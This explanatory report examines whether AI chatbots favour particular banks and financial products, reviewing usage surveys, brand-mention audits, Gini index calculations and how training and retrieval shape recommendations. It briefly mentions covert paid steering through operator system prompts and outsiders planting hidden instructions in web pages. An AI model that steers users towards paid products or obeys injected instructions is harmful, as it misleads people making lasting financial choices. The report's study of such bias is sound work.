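# Do AI chatbots favour particular banks and financial products, and can paid steering be detected?

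## How a chatbot comes to recommend a bank

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude where to open a savings account, which credit card to apply for and which fund to buy. The same few brands tend to come up in the answers. A bank may keep coming up because its accounts are good, because the web is full of text about it, or because somebody paid, and the answer can look the same in each case.

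*Brand favouring* means naming or recommending a brand more often than a stated benchmark would give, whatever the cause. The benchmark could be the quality of the product or an equal share for every bank. *Paid steering* is a change in a chatbot's recommendations caused by someone's payment or commercial interest. Counting how often a chatbot names a bank is easy, but the count alone doesn't establish brand favouring or paid steering. Brand favouring can only be shown against a benchmark, which people can dispute, and showing paid steering requires some way of working out what the chatbot would have recommended without that influence.

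### How many people ask

About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Estimates of how many of them ask about money vary widely from one pollster to another.

Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 Americans aged 21 and over in March and April 2026 (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). Three-quarters had looked for financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI tools (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Morga's title overstates AI use, because 18% of the people who sought guidance is only 13 or 14% of all adults.

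Other surveys found far higher shares. The research firm JD Power found that 51% of 4,000 consumers use AI for financial advice or information, according to American Banker's *Do you know what Gen AI is saying about your bank?*. In TD Bank's 2026 survey of 2,500 people, 55% had asked AI for financial advice, up from 10% a year earlier, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. But PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, found no such increase. Its *Consumers Ask AI Twice* reports that 22.5% of consumers in September 2026 had used generative AI to manage money in the previous twelve months, compared with 23.1% a year earlier. Wording probably explains a good part of the gap, since "advice or information" includes anyone who once asked what an index fund is.

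British data bear more directly on choosing a bank. The polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% of people who manage their own finances used AI to help. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA review that commissioned the survey, puts that at roughly 9 million adults. It also reports that 32% of people had shopped for or used a savings account in the past year and that 15% of those had AI help, which is about one British adult in twenty. Of the people who used AI for a savings account, three-quarters checked its advice against other sources and 22% followed its suggestion. Of everyone surveyed, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them.

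OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 200 million people a month ask the chatbot about budgeting, investments and similar topics.

### From the question to the answer

When someone asks a chatbot "Which bank has the best savings account?", the answer comes from a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The operator, meaning the company that runs the chatbot, adds a *system prompt* before the question. This is a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. Most of these instructions are presumably routine, such as to keep answers short or not give legal advice, but the operator could also include one to mention a partner bank.

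The chatbot may also add facts it has stored from earlier chats, which can mislead anyone who tests it casually. David Reiling, chief executive of Sunrise Banks in Minnesota, asked several chatbots every day which community bank in the Twin Cities was best for community development. When Claude put another bank first, he told it the answer was Sunrise, and eventually it started putting Sunrise first. Tim de Rosen, co-founder of AIVO, which sells monitoring of AI answers, told American Banker that the chatbot was probably just remembering Reiling. If so, anyone else asking the same question would have seen no change.

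Personal details can change a chatbot's financial advice even when no brand is involved. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, describes a University of Georgia study that asked seven chatbots the same money questions, changing only the race and gender of the imaginary person. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Different answers to two users are therefore not, on their own, evidence of paid steering.

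The chatbot may then look up web pages or other documents while answering and write its answer from them, which is called *retrieval*. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, as one about interest rates would. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search companies, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It can use saved memories and the user's rough location when rewriting the question. For a vegan user in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants in that city. Similarly, a saver in Leeds might get results only for British accounts. OpenAI ranks the results by "multiple factors" that it does not list, and a website that blocks its crawler is not eligible for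 inclusion.

A brand can gain or lose at this stage depending on how the query is worded, how the search company or OpenAI ranks the pages, or what the pages say. Some of those pages earn *affiliate commission*, a payment to a website or app when a reader it refers opens an account or buys a product.

The model then writes the answer, using what it learned in training. The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, on text gathered mainly from the web. It adjusts the model to give a high probability to the words that came next in that text. If thousands of articles about savings accounts mention the same bank, the model becomes likely to name that bank when it writes about savings accounts. The chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, according to these probabilities, which is one reason the same question can bring up a different bank on a second try.

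*Post-training* is later training that shapes how the model answers, using examples, ratings or rewards. If the people rating answers preferred well-known names, or replies that recommend one bank instead of listing eight, the model would learn to favour such answers even if nobody involved had an opinion about particular banks. Developers also use one model's output to train another, which could pass on the first model's leanings. In 2024, ChatGPT's search used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained partly on outputs from o1-preview, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*.

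Chatbots can also draw on connected apps, which banks, insurers and price comparison websites have begun to build to run inside them. Mills warns that coverage will be patchy where these links depend on one-to-one deals. Users cannot tell from the chat window how much of the market is included. OpenAI already lets paying US customers link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. It has also described a plan with the financial software company Intuit to let users get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply without leaving the chat.

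Finally, an advertisement may appear beside the answer, as it can in ChatGPT. The advertised bank may not appear in the answer.

### Why the same bank keeps coming up

Put together, these entry points leave six explanations for a repeated recommendation.

- The product is good. A chatbot that names the account with the highest rate every time is doing its job.
- The brand is prominent in the training text, because it is big, old, controversial or much discussed.
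- The pages that the chatbot retrieves favour it, whether from honest judgement or because the bank pays those sites commission.
- The operator has a financial reason to show it, such as a referral fee, a partnership or a paid placement.
- The developer trained the model to prefer it, on purpose or as a side effect of rewarding something else.
- An outsider manipulated the sources, for instance with fake reviews or with instructions hidden in a web page.

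The last of these overlaps with ordinary marketing. Banks now talk to agencies about "answer engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that chatbots pick them up, and a clearly written product page is hardly an attack. It can also help chatbots find good products they would otherwise miss. The start-up Erlin, which tracks brands in AI answers, told American Banker about a bank whose travel card is among the best for certain customers but never appeared when people asked ChatGPT. Few websites listed the card. Erlin sells help with this problem, which is a reason to doubt its claim about the card's quality. But it is plausible that chatbots overlook products that few websites list, so a product's absence from their answers is weak evidence that it is bad.

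Several explanations can hold at once, and one can lead to another. Suppose a bank with a decent account raises the commission it pays to comparison sites, and the sites move it up their rankings. The chatbot retrieves those rankings today, and next year's model trains on them. The bank is then prominent in the training text, the retrieved pages favour it, and its account is still decent. If the higher commission changed the recommendation, this is paid steering, even though the comparison sites were paid and the chatbot's operator received none of the money.

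### Sixty mentions out of a hundred

An invented example shows why a high count cannot settle the matter. A researcher asks a chatbot for the best savings account 100 times, and each answer names one bank. The chatbot names Bank A 60 times, Bank B 25 times and Bank C 15 times. Bank A's *share of mentions*, its mentions divided by all brand mentions, is 60%. The *Gini index* measures how concentrated the mentions are, from 0 when the chatbot names every brand equally often towards 1 when one brand gets every mention. For these three banks it is 0.30. If the researcher also includes seven banks that the chatbot never named, the same answers give 0.79, so the index means little without knowing which banks the researcher included.

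Whether the chatbot favours Bank A depends on the benchmark. Bank A's 60 mentions out of 100 are well above the 33 or so that each of the three banks would get from an equal split. If the benchmark is quality, the answer depends on the accounts. If A pays 4.5% and the others pay 4% on identical terms, an ideal adviser would name A all 100 times, so 60 is too few. If A pays only 3.5%, 60 is far too many.

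Suppose it does pay 3.5%. The researcher's spreadsheet could still look the same for at least three different reasons. A may have a deal with the operator and would have come up only 30 times without it, so paid steering accounts for 30 of the 60 mentions. Nobody may have paid, and A may come up often because it is the country's oldest bank, with a century of news coverage in the training text. Or A may have signed a deal that made no difference, because the chatbot would have named it 60 times anyway.

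An *outside audit* is a test that uses only the questions put to a chatbot and the answers it returns. It starts from that spreadsheet, and the auditor can learn more by changing one thing at a time and asking again. The contract with Bank A is part of the *inside evidence*, which the company normally holds. This evidence also includes system prompts, logs, training data and model weights (the numbers inside the model that are set during training).

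### Why money is a hard case

Someone can hold an overpriced fund for decades without noticing, whereas they would notice a bad kettle within a week. It is also hard to say which financial product is best. Even with a savings account, the headline rate may include a bonus that ends after a year, or come with a minimum balance or a limit on withdrawals. Credit cards combine rewards with an annual fee and an interest rate, so the right card for someone who clears the balance every month may be a terrible choice for someone who doesn't.

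Small differences in fees also compound. A sum *P* that grows at a yearly rate *r*, less a yearly fee *f*, becomes *P*(1 + *r* − *f*)ⁿ after *n* years. If $10,000 grows at 6% a year before fees, after 30 years the investor has about $55,800 with a 0.1% fee and about $43,200 with a 1% fee, a gap larger than the original investment. If two funds hold the same shares and differ only in the fee, the more expensive one is a *dominated product*, meaning that it leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome. Such products are useful for testing chatbots because no personal preference or tolerance for risk can justify recommending one.

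Customers often don't correct a poor choice, either. Mills points to low switching rates in British retail finance and to £300 billion held in low-interest accounts. An extra percentage point of interest on that money would earn savers £3 billion a year. A chatbot could therefore do a great deal of good by sending people to better accounts, but if it sent them to worse ones, the harm could continue for years before anyone noticed.

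Insurers, fund companies and lenders have long paid commission to advisers and brokers who bring them customers, which gives an adviser a reason to prefer the product that pays the most. Middlemen still matter a lot in finance. By Mills's figures, around 90% of first-time buyers in the UK got their mortgage through a broker. He expects AI to move the middleman's role elsewhere more than to eliminate it.

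A certified financial planner has a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice, but the planner Bobbi Rebell told Morga that no AI is a fiduciary, someone legally required to put the client's interests first. The FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. According to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trust AI tools and 44% wrongly believe that financial information from AI is regulated. Investment Executive's *Young investors welcome AI advice* gives the sample size as 666. A comparison website can at least list the providers it includes and leaves out, whereas a chatbot, as Mills notes, may give the customer a conversational answer without such a list.

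## Which financial brands chatbots name, and how often

In March 2025, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues published the first large count of the financial products that language models recommend, *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*. They generated 16,200 questions about savings accounts, mutual funds, shares, cryptocurrencies and mixed portfolios, varying details such as the investor's budget, time horizon and appetite for risk. They put every question to each of seven models five times, which gave 567,000 answers. A system prompt told the models to give only names and amounts, which made the answers easy to count, but few people use chatbots that way.

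The recommendations were very concentrated. The Gini index averaged 0.93 for the money recommended and 0.92 for the number of mentions, and was about as high for savings accounts as for shares. Microsoft was among the top three shares for all seven models, and Apple was in the top two for six of them. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its answers about shares. Qwen-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, put 31.6% of the money into Apple.

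Beyond these giants, the models favoured different shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had the most similar lists, with an overlap of only 0.39 out of a possible 1. Zhi and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt that might spread the recommendations more evenly, such as telling the model to treat every group fairly. On average, these lowered the index by only 0.02. The fairness instruction lowered it by 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Flash but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

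All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on current ones. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published a few months after that experiment, found that most of the models it tested consistently preferred the shares of large companies, and that models often kept their first judgement when shown evidence against it. The newer counts of bank brands come mainly from companies and use quite different methods.

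### What a Gini of 0.93 means

To calculate the index, sort the *n* products from the least recommended to the most recommended, and write *x*ᵢ for the number of times the model recommended the product in position *i*. Then

*G* = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

Suppose a chatbot names four banks 1, 1, 2 and 16 times. The multipliers (2*i* − *n* − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −3 − 1 + 2 + 48 = 46. The denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, and the index is 46/80, or 0.575. Adding six banks that the chatbot never named raises the index to 166/200, or 0.83, because *n* becomes 10 and the original four banks move to positions 7 to 10, where the multipliers are 3, 5, 7 and 9.

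Zhi and colleagues counted only products that appeared at least once, so products with no mentions did not raise the score. But products that a model names only once or twice raise it nearly as much. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 1,269 different savings products and scored 0.98, while GPT-3.5 Turbo named only 121 and scored 0.94. Gemini therefore counts as more biased by this measure, even though it offered savers more choice. Some of the 1,269 may also be different names for the same account. For mutual funds, Gemini 1.5 Flash named just 12 and scored 0.90, close to the highest possible score with 12 funds (11/12, or about 0.92).

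The index also measures concentration against an equal split between products, which makes little sense for stocks. A fund that tracks the whole US stock market holds far more of Apple and Microsoft than of a small manufacturer, so it would have a high Gini index too. Market value is a fairer benchmark, and Qwen-Plus favoured Apple even by that standard, giving it almost a third of the money when it made up well under a tenth of the US market.

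A newer study, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026), produced a much lower figure. Żatuchin put 250 questions about five industries, including financial technology (fintech), to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. In February, the Gini index over ten fintech brands that he chose in advance was 0.34. Stripe appeared in 55% of answers and PayPal in 44%. Most of his ten brands were well known, whereas Zhi and colleagues counted every product a model mentioned, however obscure. The two figures are therefore not comparable, and the lower one doesn't show that chatbots have become more even-handed since 2025.

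Żatuchin also found that answers to the same question were far more repetitive than answers to different questions. For 80% of the fintech questions, at least one of the ten brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The overall figures look fairly even because the most frequently named brand varies from question to question. But someone choosing a payment provider usually asks one question, and will probably see the same name each time they ask it.

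### The Backbase audit

The most detailed recent count of the US banks that chatbots name is Backbase's *The Compressed Market* (2026), which the company labels a draft. Backbase sells software to banks and uses the report to invite them to join its next study and receive their own visibility report, so it has a commercial reason to make banks worry about being left out of chatbots' answers.

In July 2026 Backbase put 28 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, such as which US bank is the most trusted, which is best for students and which has the lowest fees. It asked them through each company's API, the connection that other software uses in place of the chat window, with web search where the company offered it. It collected 6,881 answers and counted 8,519 mentions of banks. Five brands received 70.2% of those mentions:

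- Chase, 25.1%
- Bank of America, 17.5%
- Wells Fargo, 10.4%
- Ally, 10.2%
- Capital One, 7.1%

Chase came first and Bank of America second on all three chatbots.

Backbase's many answers come from only 28 questions, which it repeated for each of the 82 institutions it was auditing, so each chatbot answered each question about 82 times. That is plenty to learn how the chatbots respond to those questions, but it provides little evidence about other wordings. Backbase wrote the questions itself rather than taking them from real chats.

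Of the 82 institutions, 67 never appeared in the answers from their own audits. Yet when Backbase asked about each institution by name, the chatbots recognised it and described it accurately 99.1% of the time. For example, they could describe Fulton Bank and Hancock Whitney but never mentioned either unprompted. A lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for the omissions. However, the recognition test is easy because a question that names the bank gives the chatbot something to search for, so a correct description doesn't show that the model learned about the bank in training.

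The list of 82 is also strange because it includes six Federal Reserve banks, several Federal Home Loan Banks and Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders. Ordinary customers can't open an account at any of them, so a chatbot shouldn't recommend them to these customers. Including them helped raise the share of institutions that never appeared to 82%. Backbase puts the share at 70% among consumer and commercial banks alone, which is still high, and the missing banks include large ones such as M&T and KeyBank.

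Backbase also reports only a weak link between a bank's size and how often chatbots name it (a correlation of about −0.28 with its rank by assets, where rank 1 is the largest). That figure is poor evidence that size doesn't matter, because it comes from the same list, where the New York Fed ranks first by assets and was always going to score zero. In Żatuchin's fintech sample, bigger brands tended to appear more often (a rank correlation of 0.855).

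### Banks that nobody was counting

A more serious problem is that each of the 82 audits covered only the audited institution and a list of its competitors. If a chatbot recommended any other bank, Backbase didn't count it. The company argues that this hardly affects the leading brands, because nearly every audit included them.

Backbase's overall figures probably undercount some brands. In the 84 answers collected for Capital One's audit, the chatbots named Capital One 47.6% of the time. Across all 6,881 answers, it received 7.1% of mentions, or about 605, so Backbase counted it in only 9% of answers. The questions were the same, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The most likely reason is that most of the other audits weren't looking for Capital One. SoFi, an online bank, shows the same pattern, with 30% in its own audit and about 7% overall.

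If the chatbots named Capital One as often throughout as they did in its own audit, it would have about 3,300 mentions, compared with the roughly 2,100 Backbase counted for Chase. A complete count would probably raise Chase's total too, so Chase may still be first, but the published ranking isn't enough to confirm it.

Backbase calls its concentration figures conservative, arguing that counting more brands could only widen the set of names. But a wider set would normally reduce the top five's share. The five have about 5,980 of the 8,519 counted mentions, or 70%. If the chatbots also made 4,000 uncounted mentions of other banks, that share would fall to 48%. Backbase says it spot-checked the raw answers and that the uncounted names were mostly the same national and online banks that lead the table. If so, the answers may well be as concentrated as it reports, but the order of the leading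 banks is still in doubt.

Matching names causes errors too. In Chase's own audit, the software searched for "JPMorgan Chase", while the chatbots mostly wrote "Chase", so the bank that led the overall table scored only 11.9%. Żatuchin's first version overcounted the accounting firm EY because it matched the letters "ey" wherever they occurred, including inside "they" and "journey", which made EY the most-named consulting brand. After he corrected this, the count of answers naming EY fell from 2,912 to 437 and the firm dropped to sixth.

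He also shows that a fixed list can miss the most-named brand. For 19 of his 250 questions, none of the ten brands on his list for that industry appeared in even half of the answers. When another language model read those answers without the list, it found that the most-named brand was missing from the list in 18 of the 19 cases. One missing brand, Instacart, was in every answer to a question about fast delivery. Researchers can't start with a complete list because, as *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out, the set of brands that a model might recommend is neither fixed nor directly observable. The safest method is to read every answer in full and count all the brands named.

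### Chase, Ally or Mercury

American Banker reported two results in 2026 that seem to conflict. *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* (Crosman, 2026) described a study of consumer-banking questions in which JPMorgan, which owns Chase, had nearly a third of the "mindshare" across five AI services. Two months later, *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury far more often than licensed financial institutions in conversations about small-business banking.

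Both can be true, since one is about consumers and the other about small businesses. The Mercury result is harder to reconcile with Backbase, which also asked about small businesses and found Chase in 44% of the answers and Bank of America in 35%. Mercury doesn't appear in Backbase's results, probably because Backbase wasn't counting it, though the chatbots may not have named it. In Backbase's answers for freelancers, Chase appeared in 36%, Bank of America in 10%, and U.S. Bank, in third place, in 1.2% (three answers out of 245). Backbase says that a chatbot typically offers two or three names, so these answers almost certainly included other companies that it wasn't counting.

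Mercury may be a good recommendation for some businesses. It is a fintech company that provides accounts through partner banks. According to the comparison site NerdWallet, those banks use a network that spreads deposits across several institutions, which provides up to $5 million of federal deposit insurance. But Mercury doesn't accept cash and offers customer support mainly by email. It might suit a software start-up with investors' money very well, but a café that takes cash every day would need another bank. We can't tell whether the chatbots recommended Mercury too often without knowing what kind of business the testers described.

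Other counts also differ on which US banks chatbots name most often. *AI Visibility Index* (2026), a quarterly count of ChatGPT's recommendations by the market research company EMARKETER, drew on 5,600 answers about nine kinds of financial product for its first edition. *Banking AI Search* (2026), from the public relations agency 5W (5WPR), is based on 66 questions put to five AI services.

| Count | Questions | Measure | Leading brands |
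|---|---|---|---|
| Backbase, July 2026 | 28 on retail and small-business banking | Share of counted mentions | Chase 25.1%, Bank of America 17.5%, Wells Fargo 10.4% |
| EMARKETER, first quarter of 2026 | Bank accounts only | Share of answers naming the brand | Ally 73%, Capital One 69%, Discover 52% |
| 5WPR, second quarter of 2026 | 66 on savings, current accounts, cards, small business and investing | Estimated share of citations | Ally 9.2%, JPMorgan Chase 7.8%, SoFi 6.5% |

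The percentages measure different things, so comparing only the rankings is safer. Wells Fargo is third in Backbase's count and 22nd in 5WPR's. Chase, which leads Backbase's count, isn't among EMARKETER's top five for bank accounts. Nearly everyone who publishes these counts also sells something to companies that want to be named more often, but because their motives are similar, this doesn't explain why their top-ranked brands differ.

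### How the wording changes the winner

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked. In Backbase's results, Chase leads on broad questions, such as which bank is best overall or most trusted. Ally, which has no branches, leads for the lowest fees, online banking and the easiest account to open. Bank of America leads for mobile apps. Regions Bank barely appears elsewhere but comes third for retirees with 13.8%, and Backbase notes that regional banks appeared on topics where outside rankings include them. Someone could therefore make chatbots seem to favour big old banks by asking about trust, or the reverse by asking about fees.

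It makes sense for the top bank to vary with the customer's needs, since a saver who never visits a branch has little reason to care how many Chase has. The change from Chase to Ally suggests that the chatbots are responding to the question to some degree, which is hard to see in an overall ranking.

Real questions may also be narrower than the ones in these audits, and "What is the best bank?" is probably not typical. The consulting firm Bain & Company and the data company Profound analysed 6,000 questions and requests from Australian consumers in March 2026. About a third involved home loans, and people often wanted banks that met particular criteria, such as fast pre-approval. Credit card customers often pasted in a page of fees and asked what it meant.

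Follow-up questions can also change the answer. American Banker describes an AIVO Journal study in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok gave different answers to basic questions about banks, then changed them as the conversation continued. The audits in the table mostly measure answers to opening questions, but a customer about to move their savings may well ask several questions.

Results can also depend on whether researchers query a chatbot through its API or its website. Backbase and Żatuchin both used APIs. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that audits should use the chat websites instead, because consumers don't normally shop through an API. The study collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from both the consumer and API versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. An operator can give its consumer app a different system prompt or different search tools, so an API audit could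 miss the version people see.

Mention counts also don't show which brand came first, which matters if someone takes the first suggestion. In June 2026, ChatGPT named Apple in 81% of its answers about digital wallets and PayPal in 80%, according to the second edition of EMARKETER's index. It put Apple first in 75% of the answers that named Apple, but put PayPal first in only 9% of those that named PayPal.

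The results go out of date quickly. EMARKETER, which tracks ChatGPT as it changes, found that the insurer USAA appeared in 32% of insurance answers in June, down 10 percentage points from April. GPT-5.5 also named more financial brands than GPT-5.4 did. Żatuchin found almost the same shares for his fifty brands in February and September, but he requested the same model versions both times. A bank that disappears from answers after a model update therefore hasn't necessarily become worse or stopped paying for mentions.

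### Cards that Australians can't get

Country can matter even more than wording. Without a location, the chatbots tended to name global digital brands such as Revolut, Monzo and Wise, and sometimes mixed banks from several countries in one answer, so Backbase added "in United States" to every question. With the country specified, Wise appeared in 5.7% of answers and Revolut in 1.9%, mostly in connection with international transfers or expat banking, which these companies are known for.

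Naming a state in the question helped local banks, at least for customers who might want a branch. In a few trial questions about banks for small businesses, ChatGPT's first choice in Ohio was Huntington, which is based there, and its first choice in Texas was Frost Bank. But when Backbase asked for the best digital bank in Ohio or New York, it got the usual national names. This was only a spot check, but it suggests that a good part of the concentration comes from asking about the whole country, for which a national bank is a reasonable answer.

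The leaders can be completely different outside the United States. *Business banking*, a ranking by Temso, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, uses data from several countries. Its top five, which include neither Chase nor Mercury, are Revolut Business, Qonto, Finom, BBVA and Wise.

Australia provides the clearest example of a brand getting more mentions than its market share would suggest. Bain & Company and Profound tracked 100 questions about banking there in March 2026. Australia's major banks led for everyday accounts, though their shares of mentions didn't match their shares of the market. For home loans, two online lenders, Unloan and Loans.com.au, also ranked near the top, although Unloan belongs to Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest banks.

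The credit card results were worse. Chase and Capital One both had a high share of mentions, although neither offers consumer cards in Australia. A card is useless to a customer who can't get it, whatever its rewards or fees, so the chatbots favoured these two brands by almost any sensible benchmark.

Payment probably doesn't explain this, as neither bank has an obvious reason to pay for recommendations to people who can't become customers. Bain attributes it to the large amount of material about these banks on websites that chatbots draw on, but didn't test that explanation. Still, the case makes it plausible that a chatbot can strongly favour a bank when nobody has paid for the recommendation.

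### When rival chatbots agree

Some of the agreement between chatbots is too strong to be chance. In February, the three systems Żatuchin tested named the same brand most often for 57% of questions. If each had repeated its usual favourites regardless of the question, they would have agreed on about 6%. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are competitors, so a private deal between a bank and one of them wouldn't normally change what the other two recommend. The same reasoning applies to Chase's first place on all three chatbots in Backbase's audit, if a better count confirms that ranking.

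A deal with a single chatbot company is a weak explanation for the favourites that the chatbots share, but commission paid to comparison sites that all three use could still explain them. A deal could also affect brands that only one chatbot favours, and averages across several chatbots would tend to hide that effect.

None of these counts measured whether the banks named most often gave customers a better deal. 5WPR says its figures don't measure product value, customer satisfaction or the safety of deposits. Checking whether Ally deserves its 73% would mean recording the rates, fees and conditions on offer the day ChatGPT answered, then working out which account was best for the customer in the question.

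## How training data can create a preference without payment

Developers train competing chatbots on much the same public web pages, so the chatbots could end up favouring the same banks without anyone paying for it. Researchers have shown parts of this process for brands in general. The evidence for banks is thinner, because nobody seems to have counted how often each bank appears in a model's training text and compared that with how often the model recommends it.

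### From web pages to a bank's name

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is large when *p* is small. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

Suppose the training text reads "the best bank is Ally", and the model gave Ally a probability of 5% and Chase 20%. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each name. Training raises Ally's score in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and lowers Chase's in proportion to 0.20, so a mention of one bank slightly lowers its rivals' scores. Over many such sentences, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each name appears. If 400 out of 1,000 sentences continue with Chase and 100 with Ally, those probabilities are 40% for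 Chase and 10% for Ally.

The exact phrase "the best bank is" doesn't have to appear often in the training data, because models treat similar wordings in similar ways. Training on "Our top pick for savers is Ally" also makes a model more likely to complete that phrase with "Ally". An article about Chase closing a branch raises the likelihood of "Chase" much less, since it mainly affects which names the model predicts in news about branch closures.

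Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found this difference between well-known and recommended products in models that had only been through pretraining. Such models can't reliably answer questions, so they were given sentences to complete. Given "A well-known web browser is", the pretrained model behind the open chatbot Tulu 3 continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20.

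### Counting names in the training text

Most developers keep their training text private, so outside researchers can't count how often a name appears in the text used to train ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The developer of OLMo, an open model, publishes all of its training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in OLMo's 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then showed OLMo the names in pairs and asked which was more popular. For organisations, the larger of two OLMo models produced a popularity ranking that had a correlation of 0.784 with the ranking by count, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

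That figure probably overstates the link for banks. Mozafari and colleagues compared the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned organisations from a sample of 5,000, and leaving out the middle makes the ranking easier. Among the 200 most-mentioned organisations alone, the correlation was 0.427. This lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between Chase and Ally, because both are well known. The model was also estimating popularity, and it could rank Chase as the most popular bank but still recommend another.

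Studies of actual recommendations have had to use substitutes for the training text. The strong link between company size and mentions in Żatuchin's fintech sample fits the idea that bigger companies have more written about them, but he didn't measure the text. Zhi and colleagues suggest that media coverage is the root cause of the concentration they found in investment advice, but they didn't test this either. Not every model favours big companies, as Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave companies of different sizes nearly the same preference scores.

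The best substitute data come from *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, which covers cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. The researchers asked six models for brands 1,200 times with web search switched off, so the answers had to come from training. They scored each brand 1 when it came first, 1/2 when it came second and so on, then compared its average score with five measures of public attention. Google search volume was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63, followed by the amount of online discussion. This fits the pretraining explanation, because people tend to write about the brands they search for. But good products also attract searches and discussion, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

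### Fame, praise and old news

A bank can appear often in training text without much praise. Wells Fargo had years of bad press after its employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, yet it came third in Backbase's count. Perhaps the number of mentions outweighed the scandal. The model may also have learned about the scandal from one kind of text and about the bank's branches and cards from another, and a question about the best bank may bring up only the branches and cards.

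*Who Gets Named* (2026) cites a study of twelve brands that found almost no correlation (0.056) between how favourably AI systems described a brand's reputation and how often they recommended it. But with only twelve brands, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result is too imprecise to show that favourable descriptions don't matter.

The effect of recency is even harder to isolate, and none of these studies isolates it. OLMo's training text ends in December 2024, so without a web search, its answers can't reflect whether a bank raised or cut its savings rate in 2025. Old articles also stay on the web for decades, and unless the developer removes them or gives newer pages more weight, a bank can benefit from praise for an account it no longer offers.

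### What ratings do to familiar names

In a common form of post-training, people or other models compare two answers and the developer trains the model towards the one they prefer. This could favour familiar names. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and a name they recognise is an obvious one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which human ratings favoured familiar text and model judges favoured text that was easy for them to predict. That research was about writing style, so applying it to bank names is a guess, though a reasonable one.

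Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. In the standard theory, fully trained models give each answer a new probability proportional to

*p*(old) × exp(*r*/β)

where *r* is the answer's reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters prefer an answer naming a famous bank to one naming an obscure bank 60% of the time. The theory treats this as a difference in reward of ln(60/40). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the famous bank rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started at 50–50 would end up naming the famous bank 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also concludes that standard post-training can magnify small quirks in the ratings.

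Żatuchin points out that ratings could also have the opposite effect and spread recommendations more evenly, because raters who like complete, even-handed answers would reward a model for listing several options.

Parikh's main experiment suggests that post-training often moves models away from the most obvious name. In September and October 2026, he asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models most often answered Chase when asked to name, choose or recommend a bank. But when he asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?", the most common answer was Ally. Similar switches happened in 26 of the 42 categories, including running shoes, where the models named Nike but picked Brooks.

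To find out when this change happens, Parikh compared successive versions of three open models. He gave each version a short list containing the brand that the 102 models usually named and the one they usually picked. The first step after pretraining, learning from example answers, made little difference. The next step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It raised the picked brand's share against the named brand by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. These are averages over the 26 categories, so they don't show whether Ally gained.

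Parikh searched 260,000 training pairs used for OLMo 3 and found only three in which the preferred answer recommended the picked brand first. DPO also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. When he asked the smaller OLMo 3 model to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 27% before DPO to 67% after it.

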